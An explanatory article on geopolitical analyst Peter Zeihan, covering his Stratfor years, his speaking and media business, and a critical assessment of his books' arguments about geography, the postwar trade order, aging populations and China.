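# Peter Zeihan: his career from Stratfor analyst to independent geopolitical commentator

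## How did Zeihan become an analyst, and what did he do at Stratfor?

Peter Zeihan (born 1973) is an American analyst, author and public speaker who explains world events mainly through geography, population and energy. He worked at Stratfor, a private intelligence firm in Austin, Texas, from 2000 to 2012, then set up his own company, Zeihan on Geopolitics. Private intelligence firms sell analysis of political and security events to subscribers and corporate clients, and their customers may include government offices.

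Zeihan uses "geopolitics" to mean the study of how place shapes economic, political, cultural and military events. This is narrower than the usual newspaper sense of rivalry between powerful states. The host who introduced him at a 2016 conference of investment professionals described geopolitics in much the same way as Zeihan, according to the transcript that accompanies the CFA Institute's *Peter Zeihan on Geopolitics*. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review: The Accidental Superpower* quotes Zeihan's own definition and explains "place" as physical features such as rivers and mountains.

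### Education and early jobs

Zeihan grew up in Marshalltown, Iowa, where both his parents worked in education, and finished high school there in 1992. Several stories about his early career come from a single interview, which Robert Maharry published in a local newspaper in 2022 as *Marshalltown native prepares to publish fourth book on geopolitics, demography*. Zeihan told Maharry that he had planned to work in disarmament until "the Soviet Union was very rude and collapsed on me".

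Accounts of Zeihan's degrees differ in some details. He earned his first at Northeast Missouri State University, which became Truman State University in 1996. Maharry says he studied international relations with a minor in organic chemistry, while other biographies list a 1995 Bachelor of Science in political science. The discrepancy may be minor, since many American universities teach international relations within the political science department. He then studied at the University of Otago in New Zealand. Maharry mentions a degree in Asian studies there, and other accounts list a 1997 postgraduate diploma.

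The discrepancy over the Patterson School of Diplomacy and International Commerce, a graduate school at the University of Kentucky, is harder to explain. According to Maharry's article, Zeihan finished a graduate degree in economic development there, but elsewhere he is said only to have "attended". The University of Kentucky's *Patterson School conversation to feature UK alum and bestselling author Peter Zeihan* (2023) and the UK Patterson School's event page (2023), both publicity for a talk he gave in September 2023, call him an alumnus and name no degree. American universities often count former students as alumni whether or not they graduated, so the word fits either version.

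Zeihan worked in government only once. According to the introduction at the CFA Institute conference, he worked at the US embassy in Canberra, Australia, while Maharry writes that he had a State Department internship in the mid-1990s. These are probably the same job, in which case he was an intern at the embassy, not a diplomat. He told Maharry that he was put off by a "one strike rule", under which anyone who did a single thing the secretary of state disliked was out. He also said the department had no interest in being informed or in hearing policy suggestions. The only source for these claims is Zeihan's own recollection of the internship a quarter of a century later.

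Zeihan then held two more jobs. At the Center for Political and Strategic Studies, a Washington think tank founded by Susan Eisenhower, he was her office coordinator, a title that suggests administration more than research. He also worked for his uncle Henry Rayhons, a Republican member of the Iowa legislature. Zeihan says he "hated them all", and he was about to return to university to study organic chemistry when a friend from the Patterson School called to tell him about Stratfor.

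By his account, Zeihan then emailed Stratfor to urge a few changes to papers its president had published. The first reply was less than friendly, but the exchange gradually turned into a job interview, and he joined the company in 2000. Maharry does not name the president, and no other witness has told the story publicly.

### What Stratfor sold and how it reasoned

George Friedman, a political scientist, founded Stratfor in 1996. His publisher, Penguin Random House, describes it in *George Friedman* as a geopolitical publishing and consulting firm. Stratfor had about twenty employees in the late 1990s and forty by 2008. In a product sheet, it offered memberships to individuals online and to companies, universities, government and the military on request. Members received near-real-time reports on events such as revolutions and invasions, along with analyses of which events mattered.

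Some clients valued that second service most. In *Geopolitical Alpha*, Marko Papic (2021) describes a call from a large Connecticut hedge fund on May 31, 2010, when he was Stratfor's Europe analyst. The German president had just resigned, and the fund was selling everything. Papic told the client that he did not know who the president was, and reasoned that if the Europe analyst did not know the name, the office, which is largely ceremonial, could not matter. He remembers Stratfor as "fast-paced, young, and brutal" and says it taught him not to waffle.

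Nathan Hughes, who directed military analysis at Stratfor, described the firm's method around 2010 in a guest post for the US Naval Institute's blog, *Introduction: STRATFOR and Nathan Hughes*. He wrote that its analysts worked like an intelligence service rather than a newspaper. They examined the political, economic, military and geographic limits on what governments could do, and tried to avoid recommending policies.

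In a Carnegie Council interview, *Stratfor's Rodger Baker on the Rebalancing of World Politics and Asia* (2017), Stratfor vice president Rodger Baker described how analysts work. They first study how a people have organized themselves in a particular place over time, looking for pressures that outlast any one leader, and use this to build a model of how the country behaves. They then break a current question into parts, look for the information that would answer each part, and use the answers to challenge the model. Asked how to cope with an unpredictable American president, Baker advised watching for constraints that block or delay drastic change, since the bigger the country, the harder it is to change its policy quickly. The firm sold a 23-page guide, *The Intelligence Method*, under the label "tactical deconstruction and constraints-based analysis". Its worked examples were a hypothetical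 Israeli strike on Iran and a hypothetical full-scale Russian invasion of Ukraine.

Staff used the results to write a forecast for the decade, one for each year and one for each quarter, and used the shorter forecasts to adjust the longer ones. They were supposed to use every article to test whether an event fitted the trends already identified. In *How Grading Our Work Makes Us Better Forecasters* (2020), Stratfor conceded that this arrangement "opens us up to compounding errors", since a mistake in one forecast can spread to those built on it, and described a self-assessment process dating from the company's early years.

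Reasoning from constraints can rule out what a government is unable to do, but it is much weaker at predicting which of the remaining options the government will choose or when something will happen. After leaving Stratfor, Papic kept the idea of constraints but ranked politics and economics above geography, and rejected "a narrow, inflexible view that geography and history predetermine outcomes". In *Riesgo geopolítico: las constricciones que condicionan el futuro*, a review of Papic's book, Emili J. Blasco (2021) read this as an attempt to settle scores with Friedman's Stratfor and thought it caricatured Friedman's analysis.

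### The Geography of Recession, step by step

Zeihan's signed articles show how he used the method. One of the earlier surviving articles is an analysis of Germany from March 2005, which a forum user reposted in *The Re-Emergence of Germany* (2005). Its opening line calls "location matters" the first lesson of geopolitical theory. The fullest example is Zeihan's *The Geography of Recession* (2009). Published in June, during the worldwide slump, it set out to explain why the United States, where the crisis began, was suffering less than other countries.

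The American part of the argument runs as follows.

1. The Midwest is the world's largest continuous stretch of arable land.
2. The Mississippi and its tributaries form the largest connected network of navigable rivers, and the network lies on top of that farmland. Barrier islands shelter coastal shipping along Texas and the East Coast, so boats can travel between the coasts and almost any part of the Midwest.
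3. Moving goods by water is cheap, and nature supplied the waterways free. Other countries have to raise money for roads and railways before their economies can start. Americans could spend that money on other things, which made capital plentiful.
4. Canada and Mexico have less usable land and poorer transport, and neither is a military threat. The United States therefore needs no large standing army on its borders.
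5. With few problems that only a state could solve, the government tends to leave the economy alone, and private investors put labor and capital where they earn most.
6. This produces bubbles and recessions, but also strong growth over the long run. The geographic advantages were intact in 2009, so the recession would pass, and recovery might already be near.

Zeihan then applied the same reasoning to other regions. Russia has no connected river network in its farmland and no good warm-water port, and it is open to invasion, so its poor economy must pay for railways, roads and large armies. Only central planning can gather enough resources, but it is wasteful. In China, the Yellow River floods and is hard to navigate, and the best harbors are in the south, which is hard for Beijing to control. The government maintains unity through cheap loans from state banks, which keep people employed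 but leave producers dependent on foreign buyers. Europe's good rivers do not connect, so the continent stayed divided into states that distrust cross-border finance and rely on local banks. Since the crisis had hit banks hardest, Zeihan thought Europe's recession "could well prove to be the worst of all".

RFE/RL's *Geography Is Destiny* recommended the article and repeated its comparison of Russian output, which had fallen 9.5 percent over twelve months, with American output, which had fallen 2.6 percent.

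The chain is coherent as an account of long-run differences between countries, and readers can check each link, but it is weaker as an explanation of one recession. Russia had the same rivers and borders during the preceding boom, so they cannot by themselves explain a collapse in 2009. Zeihan did not mention oil, Russia's main export, whose price had crashed in the second half of 2008. His own figures also weaken his argument about Europe. He described Britain as having an almost American free-market system and Germany as a country of careful planning, yet by his figures banks supplied 84 percent of financing in Britain, 76 percent in Germany and 40 percent in the United States.

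### Germany, China and the Caucasus

Zeihan is the only named author of two essays from March 2010, part of a series in which Stratfor revised its views of Germany, China and Iran. He wrote as "we" and "STRATFOR" throughout both.

In *Germany: Mitteleuropa Redux* (2010), Zeihan recalled that Stratfor had always expected the euro to fail, because rich and poor economies need different interest rates. Cheap credit would load the weaker members with debt, and discontent would break up the currency and then the European Union. Much of the first part of this forecast had come true. But on March 13 the German finance minister, Wolfgang Schäuble, had suggested expelling members that could not repair their finances, which Zeihan took as a sign that Germany was in charge. By what he called back-of-the-envelope math, Germany had gained a cost advantage of roughly 25 percent over Greece, Portugal, Spain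 and Italy in a decade. Those countries were borrowing from Germany to buy German goods. Zeihan now called the euro Germany's springboard, although Stratfor had previously seen it as a restraint on the country.

*China: Crunch Time* (2010) followed two weeks later. Zeihan argued that the Chinese state captured nearly all household and business savings and lent them to favored firms below market rates, which kept people employed but was wasteful. Stratfor had thought this weakness would bring China down as it had Japan, and in its decade forecast that January it had predicted an economic collapse. "Now, we're not so sure," Zeihan wrote, because access to the American market had been holding the system up. After 1945 the United States had let its allies sell freely in that market in return for wide control over their security policy, a bargain that Zeihan calls the Order in his later books.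 Washington later extended the trading privilege to China to turn it against the Soviet Union. If the Obama administration now put American exports first, China would lose this protection and could do little in reply. Zeihan cited an internal Chinese estimate that halting purchases of US government debt would raise American interest rates by perhaps 0.75 percentage points.

In both essays Zeihan said he had changed his mind. He revised the causes he gave, but his conclusions barely changed. He still did not think the euro could work in the long run, and he ended the China essay by describing a race between China's own imbalances and American trade policy to "smash China first". His figures for China also changed. In June 2009 he had written that exports made up roughly half of China's economic activity and had fallen by half. Nine months later he put China's dependence on trade at 36 percent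 of GDP and the fall in exports at nearly a fifth. He may have been using different periods and measures, but he did not explain the change.

Much of Zeihan's signed work in his remaining time at the firm was about European finance. He and Papic analyzed the Greek debt crisis in February 2010 and returned to it in *Germany's Choice: Part 2* (2011). The online journal *American Diplomacy* reprinted Zeihan's *Europe: The New Plan* (2011) with an editor's note that it rarely took pieces from elsewhere. Finance was an unlikely subject for Stratfor. Papic recalls that hardly anyone there cared about financial markets and that most staff meetings dealt with missiles, car bombs and jihad.

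Zeihan also published his first book in these years, *A Crucible of Nations* (2011), written with Lauren Goodrich. It is a 136-page study of the Caucasus, issued through the self-publishing service CreateSpace with Stratfor listed as a third author. According to its published description, Russia, Iran and Turkey were all gaining strength at once and were drawn, willingly or not, to the border zone between them. Stratfor's unsigned article *The Geography of the Caucasus* (2012) discusses the same region in the same way, though the firm did not link it to the book. The article traces the independence of the Abkhazians and Ossetians to rainfall. The western mountains are higher and catch more rain, so the rivers cut deep valleys where small peoples can hold out against Georgian rule. The article also uses age structure, the share of a population in each age group, to forecast that Russia's shrinking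 population could make its military position in the region untenable as soon as 2020.

### Did he help develop Stratfor's models?

Zeihan's promotional biographies credit him with more than the record of his articles shows. BenBella Books' *Peter Zeihan* says he "helped develop the analytical models for Stratfor". Open to Debate's *Peter Zeihan* describes him as part of the "core team that built Stratfor" into a consultancy and publishing house.

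Zeihan did not found Stratfor or originate its approach. Friedman had been running the company for four years when Zeihan arrived, and he kept using its central vocabulary after he left. Geopolitical Futures, the firm Friedman set up in 2015, also forecasts from the "imperatives and constraints" of the main powers. The word "models" could also mislead, because Zeihan's signed articles contain charts and figures but no equations or estimated probabilities. The models are chains of reasoning in prose, such as the argument linking the Mississippi to American capitalism.

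Zeihan probably contributed to Stratfor's method, though how much is unknown. In a firm of twenty to forty people, a senior analyst who stayed twelve years could hardly avoid shaping how colleagues worked, and Stratfor let him announce under his own name that its view of Germany and China had changed. The MercatorNet reprint of *The Geography of Recession* lists him as a senior analyst, while the Hachette Book Group gives his final post as vice president of analysis, so he was probably promoted after the middle of 2009. But Hughes wrote that everything at Stratfor was "collaborative and integrated", which makes it difficult to credit any part of the method to one person, and the specific claim about Zeihan's role rests on biographies written to promote him.

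### Departure

Zeihan left Stratfor in 2012. By January 2013 the CFA Institute presented him as the founder of his own firm, in *Geopolitical Analysis from Peter Zeihan* (2013). His biographies give the year he left and his last job title but no reason for the move, and Maharry writes only of his "branching out on his own". Hackers from the Anonymous movement had broken into Stratfor's computers in December 2011, and WikiLeaks began publishing the company's emails in February 2012, but there is no documented connection between the breach and his departure.

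## How has he made a living and found an audience since 2012?

Zeihan set up Zeihan on Geopolitics to sell custom analysis to a small group of clients. The company now sells talks, executive briefings, books and subscriptions, and gives away a newsletter and short videos. Almost all of this depends on Zeihan himself, who gives the talks, writes the books and appears in the videos.

### Talks, briefings and the people who buy them

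On its home page, Zeihan on Geopolitics advertises "customized executive briefings" for financial professionals, Fortune 500 firms, energy investors, and associations in industry, electric power and farming. *Breaking Down Peter Zeihan's Business Model*, from the online-business newsletter The Write to Roam, guesses that each briefing is a research project for a single company but says this is uncertain. Since the home page says that Zeihan "presents" the briefings, they are probably closer to private talks than to written reports.

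His standard biography lists slightly different clients: energy majors, financial institutions, business associations, agricultural interests, universities and the US military. The same list appears almost word for word on the websites of his publisher BenBella Books, the online news outlet Straight Arrow News and the US Naval Postgraduate School (*SECNAV Guest Lecture*, 2024). Zeihan's company almost certainly supplied the text for all three, so they do not independently confirm the list.

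Other evidence supports parts of the list. The Naval Postgraduate School has hosted him twice. *Keynote Speaker Peter Zeihan*, from the speakers' bureau Rave Speakers, quotes JP Morgan Asset Management as saying that he had spoken at a few of its highest-level events for top clients, and the Industrial Asset Management Council as calling him its best speaker in years. How much each group of clients pays and how often they rehire him are not public.

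Speaking bureaus publish asking prices for Zeihan's talks, though without dates. Key Speakers lists $40,000 for an online talk and $60,000 for an appearance in the United States. Gotham Artists' *Peter Zeihan Speaker Profile* gives a range of $50,000 to $75,000, and Rave Speakers asks for $75,000 plus airfare. These prices do not show how much Zeihan earns, because event organizers may negotiate and the bureau takes a share.

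The number of talks is also uncertain. According to The Write to Roam, Zeihan told the podcaster Joe Rogan that he had given 179 seminars in the previous year, probably 2022. At $40,000 each, they would have brought in about $7 million, but some may have been online, discounted or free. The newsletter's guess that the company earns a seven-figure sum each year is plausible, since 25 talks at $40,000 would bring in $1 million.

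### Why the books and videos matter to the speaking business

Zeihan told Maharry in 2022 that speaking was "still, today, 70 percent of our money". He began his first solo book, *The Accidental Superpower* (2014), because he had few clients at the new company and plenty of free time. He described a book as "a calling card" that "establishes gravitas for speakers", and said he was shocked when this one made a profit.

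Zeihan's videos, books and talks support one another. The free videos bring him to the attention of conference organizers, and a book gives them a reason to present him as an authority. He earns a fee for the talk, which also helps sell books. Rave Speakers says that many organizers offer signed copies as part of the package, and that Zeihan usually takes questions for 30 to 45 minutes, so people who have read the books can press him on details.

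Zeihan's company, Zeihan on Geopolitics, said in a set of newsletters from September 2024, *What Does the Future Hold for Taiwan and Semiconductors?* (2024), that it was giving all its earnings from books, in every format, to the Ukraine fund of MedShare, a medical aid charity. This fits the account above, since a writer who lived on royalties could hardly afford to give them away.

YouTube advertising probably earns him much less than speaking. The Write to Roam estimated that his channel drew about 1.5 million views a week and earned $5 per thousand views, or $7,500 a week. That would be $390,000 a year, about as much as five to ten talks at the advertised fees. According to the newsletter, he also offered more than half a dozen recorded webinars at $650 to $750 each, on subjects such as inflation and the effects of the Ukraine war on energy, food and materials. The prices suggest they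 were meant for companies.

Zeihan gave the 70 percent figure himself, two years before he began selling subscriptions, so speaking may now make up a smaller share of the company's income.

### What this kind of business may reward

No study has compared Zeihan's paid talks with his other work, so the effect of this business on his analysis can only be inferred. Conference organizers want a talk that people will enjoy, remember and connect with their own industry, which favors a clear story with large consequences over a list of possible outcomes with probabilities. The two clients quoted by Rave Speakers mainly mention a standing ovation, high audience ratings and an energetic style. Neither says that a forecast came true. A speaker hired for one afternoon may also never face the same audience again after a forecast fails, whereas Stratfor's subscribers received a new forecast every quarter.

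Rave Speakers also promises "industry-specific forecasts that change meaningfully depending on the audience". The bureau's examples suggest that Zeihan changes the subject for each audience but keeps the same underlying forecast, a breakdown of global trade followed by rapid growth in North America. Energy companies hear about shale and pipelines, farm groups about fertilizer and shipping, and manufacturers about moving production closer to home.

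That forecast is welcome news for Zeihan's mostly North American clientele, but their fees did not create the view behind it. In 2009, as a salaried analyst at Stratfor, he was already arguing that geography gave the United States lasting advantages. The speaking market may have rewarded him for holding this view and given him little reason to drop it. He also told Maharry that he is personally "an internationalist, a globalist and a green", and that he puts his heart "in a safe deposit box" when he works. If so, he would prefer to keep the trading system whose end he forecasts.

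But companies that lose money by investing on bad advice can stop hiring the adviser. Zeihan also has many buyers instead of one employer, so he can risk offending some of them.

### The newsletter, the videos and the podcast

Zeihan was already appearing in short videos at Stratfor. In January 2013 the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, posted seven clips of him discussing subjects such as Russia's population and Arctic drilling. Three came from Stratfor's video series.

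His free newsletter now consists mainly of a few written paragraphs, a video and a transcript. He often films outdoors while hiking. A September 2024 video on Taiwan and semiconductors shows him above a canyon in Yosemite National Park, answering a question from the audience. The company does little editing. In another video from that month, he says he is in Germany, then corrects himself and says he is in Colorado, and the transcript misspells German chancellor Olaf Scholz's surname as "Schultz".

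The podcast, *The Peter Zeihan Podcast Series*, uses the audio from these videos. Most of the episodes listed on Play Podcasts from August to October 2024 run three to eight minutes, and the longest runs eleven. They cover a civil war in Myanmar, the six-day working week in Greece, Mexican cartels in the avocado trade and a quartz mine in North Carolina. Zeihan recorded at least seven of the August episodes on one backpacking trip in late July.

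Episode 458 of Zeihan's podcast came out on October 17, 2024, and Play Podcasts lists episode 798 in December 2025, a rate of between five and six episodes a week. If he kept a similar pace from the start, the podcast began around the beginning of 2023, but this is an estimate based only on the episode numbers. The newsletter and the YouTube channel were both running before the subscription service opened in 2024. The free newsletter was still appearing in July 2026, when Zeihan on Geopolitics' *Ukraine’s Military Reshuffling Highlights Resource Problems* (2026) went out.

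Zeihan comments on a different country or industry every weekday, which few specialists would do. He can cover so many because he applies the same few factors to each. His videos leave little room for sources or for arguments against his view, so viewers who want to check a claim usually have to look elsewhere.

### Patreon

Until autumn 2024, Zeihan promised in his newsletters that they and his videos "will always be free". On October 1 he opened a page on Patreon, a website where followers pay creators a regular fee. His company, Zeihan on Geopolitics, announced in *Announcing Peter Zeihan's Patreon Page* that paying members would get new material first and everyone else would get it later. That day's podcast notice gave the delay on YouTube as a week. He kept his promise, since the material was still free after the delay.

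Zeihan on Geopolitics' *Join Patreon, Watch The Live Q&A, And Support MedShare in the Process* (2024) lists the benefits of the paid level, "The Analyst", as early access, a community forum, a daily news digest and live question sessions, the next due on October 23. The company also promised that, for the rest of the year, it would give MedShare the fees of everyone who joined that month. Free members of the Patreon page get the delayed version.

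Zeihan does not always release episodes to Patreon members first. Podcast listeners received episode 798, part of a series on the American technology industry, at the same time.

### How large is the audience?

No reliable public count exists of Zeihan's newsletter readers or paying Patreon members. His home page and the bureaus that sell his talks give no figures for either. YouTube displays a subscriber total for his channel, but his biographies and publicity pages do not give dated totals that would show its growth. The total is also an imprecise measure of his audience, because subscribing is free and many subscribers to any channel rarely watch it.

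The best available figure is The Write to Roam's estimate of 1.5 million views a week, which dates from some time between January 2023 and the opening of the Patreon page. Someone who watched a new video every weekday would account for five of those views, and the total includes views of older videos. Even if all the views had gone to five new videos, they would have averaged about 300,000 each.

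The short written posts on his YouTube channel, Zeihan on Geopolitics, get far fewer reactions. The most popular post visible on a mirror of the channel in spring 2026, about the fees Iran was charging ships in the Gulf, had 907 likes and 312 replies. Most viewers never react to such posts, so these numbers are a poor guide to the size of his audience.

### From investment conferences to Joe Rogan

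Zeihan first made his name as an independent analyst among investors. The CFA Institute booked him for its Middle East conference in Dubai in March 2013, and its announcement quoted the investor John Mauldin, who called him "one of the very sharpest thinkers" he relied on. Zeihan spoke at another institute conference in 2016. According to Maharry, by 2022 Fox News and Bloomberg were often inviting him to discuss his work.

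He also became a commentator for Straight Arrow News. His biography there describes his March 2020 book as his latest, which suggests that he joined before his next book came out in June 2022. This is weak evidence, because organizations often keep using old biographies.

In January 2023 he was the guest on episode 1921 of *The Joe Rogan Experience*, one of the most popular podcasts in the world. He spoke for hours to an audience that had no professional reason to follow geopolitics. The welcome page of Zeihan on Geopolitics still mentions Rogan first among Zeihan's media appearances. No published figures show how many of Rogan's listeners went on to follow Zeihan.

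Zeihan has spoken twice at the Naval Postgraduate School. On May 31, 2023, he gave a lecture called "The Green Wars", which the school announced in *Peter Zeihan VIP Lecture* (2023). He returned on February 27, 2024, for a conversation with Alan Howard of the school's Energy Academic Group. This was part of a guest lecture series named after the secretary of the navy, but it was a university talk, not a briefing for the secretary.

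During 2025 Zeihan mainly used his own channels, posting near-daily videos and holding live sessions for Patreon members, including one on November 21. In early 2026 he gave an interview about Donald Trump's first year back in office. Around the fourth anniversary of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the former British armed forces minister James Heappey interviewed him on Times Radio, a British station, about the war and a possible American attack on Iran.

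### Does he influence decisions?

Zeihan reaches people who make decisions. According to his biographies, former US senator Mitt Romney, the journalist Fareed Zakaria and the political scientist Ian Bremmer have recommended his books. His home page includes praise for *The End of the World Is Just the Beginning* (2022) from Patrick Donahoe, an American major general. But none of these endorsements mentions a vote, an order or an investment that Zeihan changed.

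Some commentators credit Zeihan with foreseeing American policy. In *The Accidental Superintendent*, Childress (2026) argues that Zeihan predicted much of what the United States did that year in Venezuela, Cuba and Iran. Childress's explanation of the policy change leaves little room for Zeihan's influence. He argues that earlier presidents understood the problems but thought they would lose too much support at home if they acted, and that policy changed because a different president was making that judgment. Childress does not say that this president had taken Zeihan's advice.

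Zeihan's influence on companies would be harder to detect. A manufacturer that moved a factory after hearing him speak would have little reason to announce it, and might already have been considering the move because of tariffs or shipping costs. The lack of public examples leaves little support for the claim that he shapes his clients' decisions, though it does not prove that they ignore him.

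## What do his books argue?

Zeihan makes the same basic argument in all four books on geopolitics he published between 2014 and 2022. Rivers, farmland and oceans made the United States rich and hard to invade. After 1945 Washington built a system he calls the Order, offering other countries safe shipping and access to the American market if they sided with it against the Soviet Union. When the Soviet Union collapsed, Washington had little reason to maintain it. Many of the countries that depend most on trade also have aging populations, so they would struggle to replace lost foreign customers with their own. Zeihan concludes that the Order will end, trade will shrink and the United States will suffer least.

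### Rivers and oceans

Zeihan begins with what he calls the balance of transport, the idea that the best-placed countries are easy to move around in and hard to attack from outside. His model is ancient Egypt, where the Nile watered fields and carried traffic while deserts kept invaders away.

According to a 2021 Astral Codex Ten reader review of *The Accidental Superpower*, Zeihan puts the cost of moving a container one mile at 17 cents by water and $2.40 by truck, about fourteen times as much. In an interview with Fareed Zakaria, he said water transport costs a twelfth as much as land transport. He counts 14,650 miles of navigable river in the United States, about 2,000 each in China and Germany, and 1,000 in France.

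Much of this repeats *The Geography of Recession*, but Zeihan's books add two technologies to the argument. Deepwater navigation, meaning the ships, instruments and weapons needed to cross oceans, let countries with good harbors trade and fight far away. Industrialization multiplied what they could produce. The United States had the rivers, capital and harbors on two oceans to benefit from both.

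Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2023) says Zeihan often sounds "more like a real estate salesman than a scholar". River mileage is a crude measure. Zeihan calls the Yangtze China's only navigable river, yet it carries more cargo than any other river in the world. American trucks and trains carry far more freight than river barges. Zeihan answers that competition from the rivers keeps the price of other transport down. Even so, the rivers better explain how the United States became rich than why it should stay ahead.

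### The bargain after 1945

By Zeihan's account, the US Navy grew from fewer than 400 vessels to 6,800 during the Second World War, while most of the other large fleets were sunk. Washington could have tried to build an empire, but it did not want to occupy other countries indefinitely while facing the Soviet Union, so it offered a bargain instead. *Navy Good, Future Unraveling* (Doughty, 2023) quotes a passage from Zeihan's 2022 book that describes the terms. The United States would use "the only navy of size to survive the war" to protect everyone's trade, and would open its own market. In return, its partners would side with it against the Soviets.

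Germany and Japan gained the resources and markets they had gone to war for. Small countries could trade without a fleet, and companies could spread production across borders. In *The End of the World As We Know It*, a 2022 podcast from the investment firm William Blair, Zeihan gave the example of an iPhone, which has about 1,100 parts and 10,000 steps in its supply chain.

In 2014 Zeihan called this system "Bretton Woods", after a 1944 conference in New Hampshire. The name is misleading because the delegates agreed on exchange rates and founded the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, but made no bargain about naval protection. American policy took shape over several years, so Zeihan's account is more accurate as a description of the result than as the story of a single offer.

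He also counts the American trade deficit, about $700 billion when he wrote, as part of what the Order costs the United States. The Astral Codex Ten reviewer objects that a trade deficit is not a cost, because Americans receive goods for the money they spend abroad. If the deficit is excluded, the cost of the Order is mainly military spending, and the financial case for ending it is weaker.

### Why would the United States withdraw?

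Reviewers dispute this step more than any other. Zeihan wrote in 2014 that Americans would abandon the Order, "maybe next week, maybe ten years from now". He argued that their money no longer bought them allies against the Soviet Union, and that shale oil and gas were ending their need for Middle Eastern energy. He added on the William Blair podcast that the more populist, anti-globalist candidate had won each of the last seven or eight presidential elections. Joe Biden's victory over Donald Trump in 2020 is hard to fit into that pattern.

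In a VoegelinView review of *Disunited Nations* (2020), Michael Colebrook, a philosopher and army reserve intelligence officer, writes that Zeihan does not even try to prove this premise in the book. Readers have to go back to *The Absent Superpower* for the evidence. Colebrook finds it hard to imagine the United States abandoning most of its bases, and points out that it was adding troops in Poland while removing some from Germany.

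The economist Noah Smith makes a similar objection in Noahpinion's *Book Review*. Smith cites Biden's support for Ukraine and for alliances in Asia, and suggests that a coalition including India, Europe and Japan could share the work of protecting trade. China might help too, because it would suffer badly if the sea lanes closed.

Zeihan doubts that anyone could patrol the world's oceans. He told William Blair that doing so would take about 800 destroyers and that the US Navy had 70, having spent thirty years concentrating on aircraft carriers. He thinks no coalition could make up the difference. But he also calls 2019 the last great year for the world economy. If trade was flourishing that year with roughly the same fleet, it probably does not need 800 destroyers.

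Some readers think events have supported him. Ladner (2017) argued that developments since *The Accidental Superpower* came out had made an American withdrawal more believable. Bayesian Investor credits Zeihan with foreseeing weaker American support for trade but doubts his reasons for it. The Astral Codex Ten reviewer thinks governments would have strong incentives to cooperate if the United States stepped back, but suspects that it will step back eventually.

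This disagreement comes partly from treating trade policy and the naval protection of shipping as one policy. A president can raise tariffs and still have the navy protect other countries' ships. Zeihan's evidence about voters is mostly about their dislike of free trade, but his most violent forecasts depend on the United States no longer protecting those ships.

### Aging populations

Zeihan divides economic life into four stages. Children cost money to raise and educate. Young workers borrow and spend. Older workers earn more, pay more tax and save for retirement, and their savings make credit cheaper for everyone else. Retirees draw on those savings and on public pensions.

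He thinks the large baby boom generation supplied much of the cheap money of the 2000s, some of which paid for growth in southern Europe, Brazil and India. As boomers retire, they move their savings from stocks and bonds into cash and government debt, and the smaller generation behind them cannot replace the lost investment. Countries with few young adults also have too few customers at home, so they must sell abroad. The United States has a large millennial generation and absorbs immigrants easily. In 2014, Zeihan expected the worst of its financial strain to be over by 2030.

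Marko Galjak (2023), a demographer in Belgrade, reviewed *The End of the World Is Just the Beginning* for the journal *Stanovništvo* and thinks Zeihan's pessimism about population may be justified. Even if birth rates rose in countries where they have long been low, there would be too few young people to make much difference. But Galjak says that Zeihan ignores longer lives and rising productivity, and that income per person need not fall just because the population does.

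Japan is a difficult case for Zeihan. In the same podcast interview, he said he did not see how Japan, Germany and Italy could pay for the automation they needed, then ranked Japan just below the United States because it had already automated successfully. He also expects aging to make credit expensive, but Japan's interest rates stayed close to zero for decades as its population aged. He could reply that Japan aged early, while other countries still had plenty of savings. That might explain the interest rates, but not his contradictory assessments of Japan's prospects.

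### What happens when trade shrinks

Zeihan argues that when war, piracy or sanctions make shipping more expensive, companies buy fewer parts from far away and specialize less. Production then falls, incomes fall with it, and countries can afford fewer of the imports their remaining industries rely on. He calls the result "decivilization". In a passage that the economist Arnold Kling quotes in a review for Econlib, Zeihan writes that a one percent rise in the cost of a minor part "largely obliterates the economics of an existing supply chain".

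That figure looks much too low. Container shipping prices rose several-fold in 2021, yet world trade still grew that year. Smith points to the 1930s, when trade fell by half as a share of the world economy. War then disrupted shipping for years, but people outside the main war zones did not return to the living standards of 1870.

More broadly, Smith argues that Zeihan underestimates how quickly companies can change the materials they use. For instance, Zeihan treated cobalt as essential for electric car batteries, but carmakers including Tesla were already switching to cobalt-free batteries. Other countries could also process more metal if China processed less.

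Zeihan's argument is stronger for food. He told William Blair that if a camera part arrives two months late, customers get their phones two months late, but a farmer who plants or fertilizes two months late loses the season's crop. A handful of countries produce most of the world's potash, a mineral used in fertilizer, and Galjak reports Zeihan's estimate that building new production would take at least a decade. A shortage could therefore do a lot of damage before anyone found a substitute.

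The United States avoids the worst effects in this scenario because it can feed itself, produces its own energy and sells most of its goods at home. Mexico can supply lower-wage workers for factories that move closer to American customers.

### China as a worked example

China is the biggest loser in the 2022 book, according to Galjak, who counts 327 mentions of the country. The argument below uses figures Zeihan gave on the William Blair podcast.

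1. China has few navigable rivers, and its politics, industry and best ports are in different regions. This long made it difficult to unite and develop.
2. The Order ended the threat from Japan and gave China safe access to raw materials and foreign customers.
3. China now imports 85 percent of its energy, and 85 percent of those imports come by tanker from the Persian Gulf. Together, these figures would mean that about 72 percent of its energy comes from the Gulf.
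4. It has a very large navy, but 90 percent of its ships can sail only 1,000 miles from shore, or 400 in combat. A couple of hostile destroyers in the Indian Ocean could stop the tankers.
5. Its population will halve by 2050, leaving too few workers and consumers to keep the economy going.
6. Once American protection ends, China loses its energy and its markets together. In Zeihan's words, "China dies this decade".

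The energy figure is far off. Coal supplies more than half of China's energy, and China mines most of that coal itself. It imports about 70 percent of its oil, and roughly half of those imports come from the Middle East, so a blockade would cause serious harm. But it would not cut off most of the country's energy or push China back to the pre-industrial standard of living that Zeihan predicts.

Zeihan's forecast that China's population will halve is also extreme. The United Nations' 2024 projections show it falling from about 1.42 billion to 1.26 billion by 2050, a drop of around a tenth. The workforce will shrink faster than the total population, which supports his concern about aging.

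Zeihan also overstates China's dependence on trade. Exports fell from more than a third of Chinese GDP in 2006 to about a fifth in 2022, according to World Bank data. He told William Blair that imported parts accounted for about 80 percent of the value added in the Chinese economy. This cannot be true, because value added excludes the cost of parts and materials.

Zeihan ranks Japan above China partly because Japan's navy can protect distant supplies. Smith questions this too, because he thinks China's navy is already the stronger one and can certainly deal with pirates. Zeihan replies that the number of ships matters less than how far they can sail. That is a reasonable point about a war with the United States or India, but not about piracy.

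With corrected figures, Zeihan's argument suggests that China would suffer badly in a long naval war and will grow more slowly as it ages, but not that the country will collapse within ten years.

### Is Zeihan a determinist?

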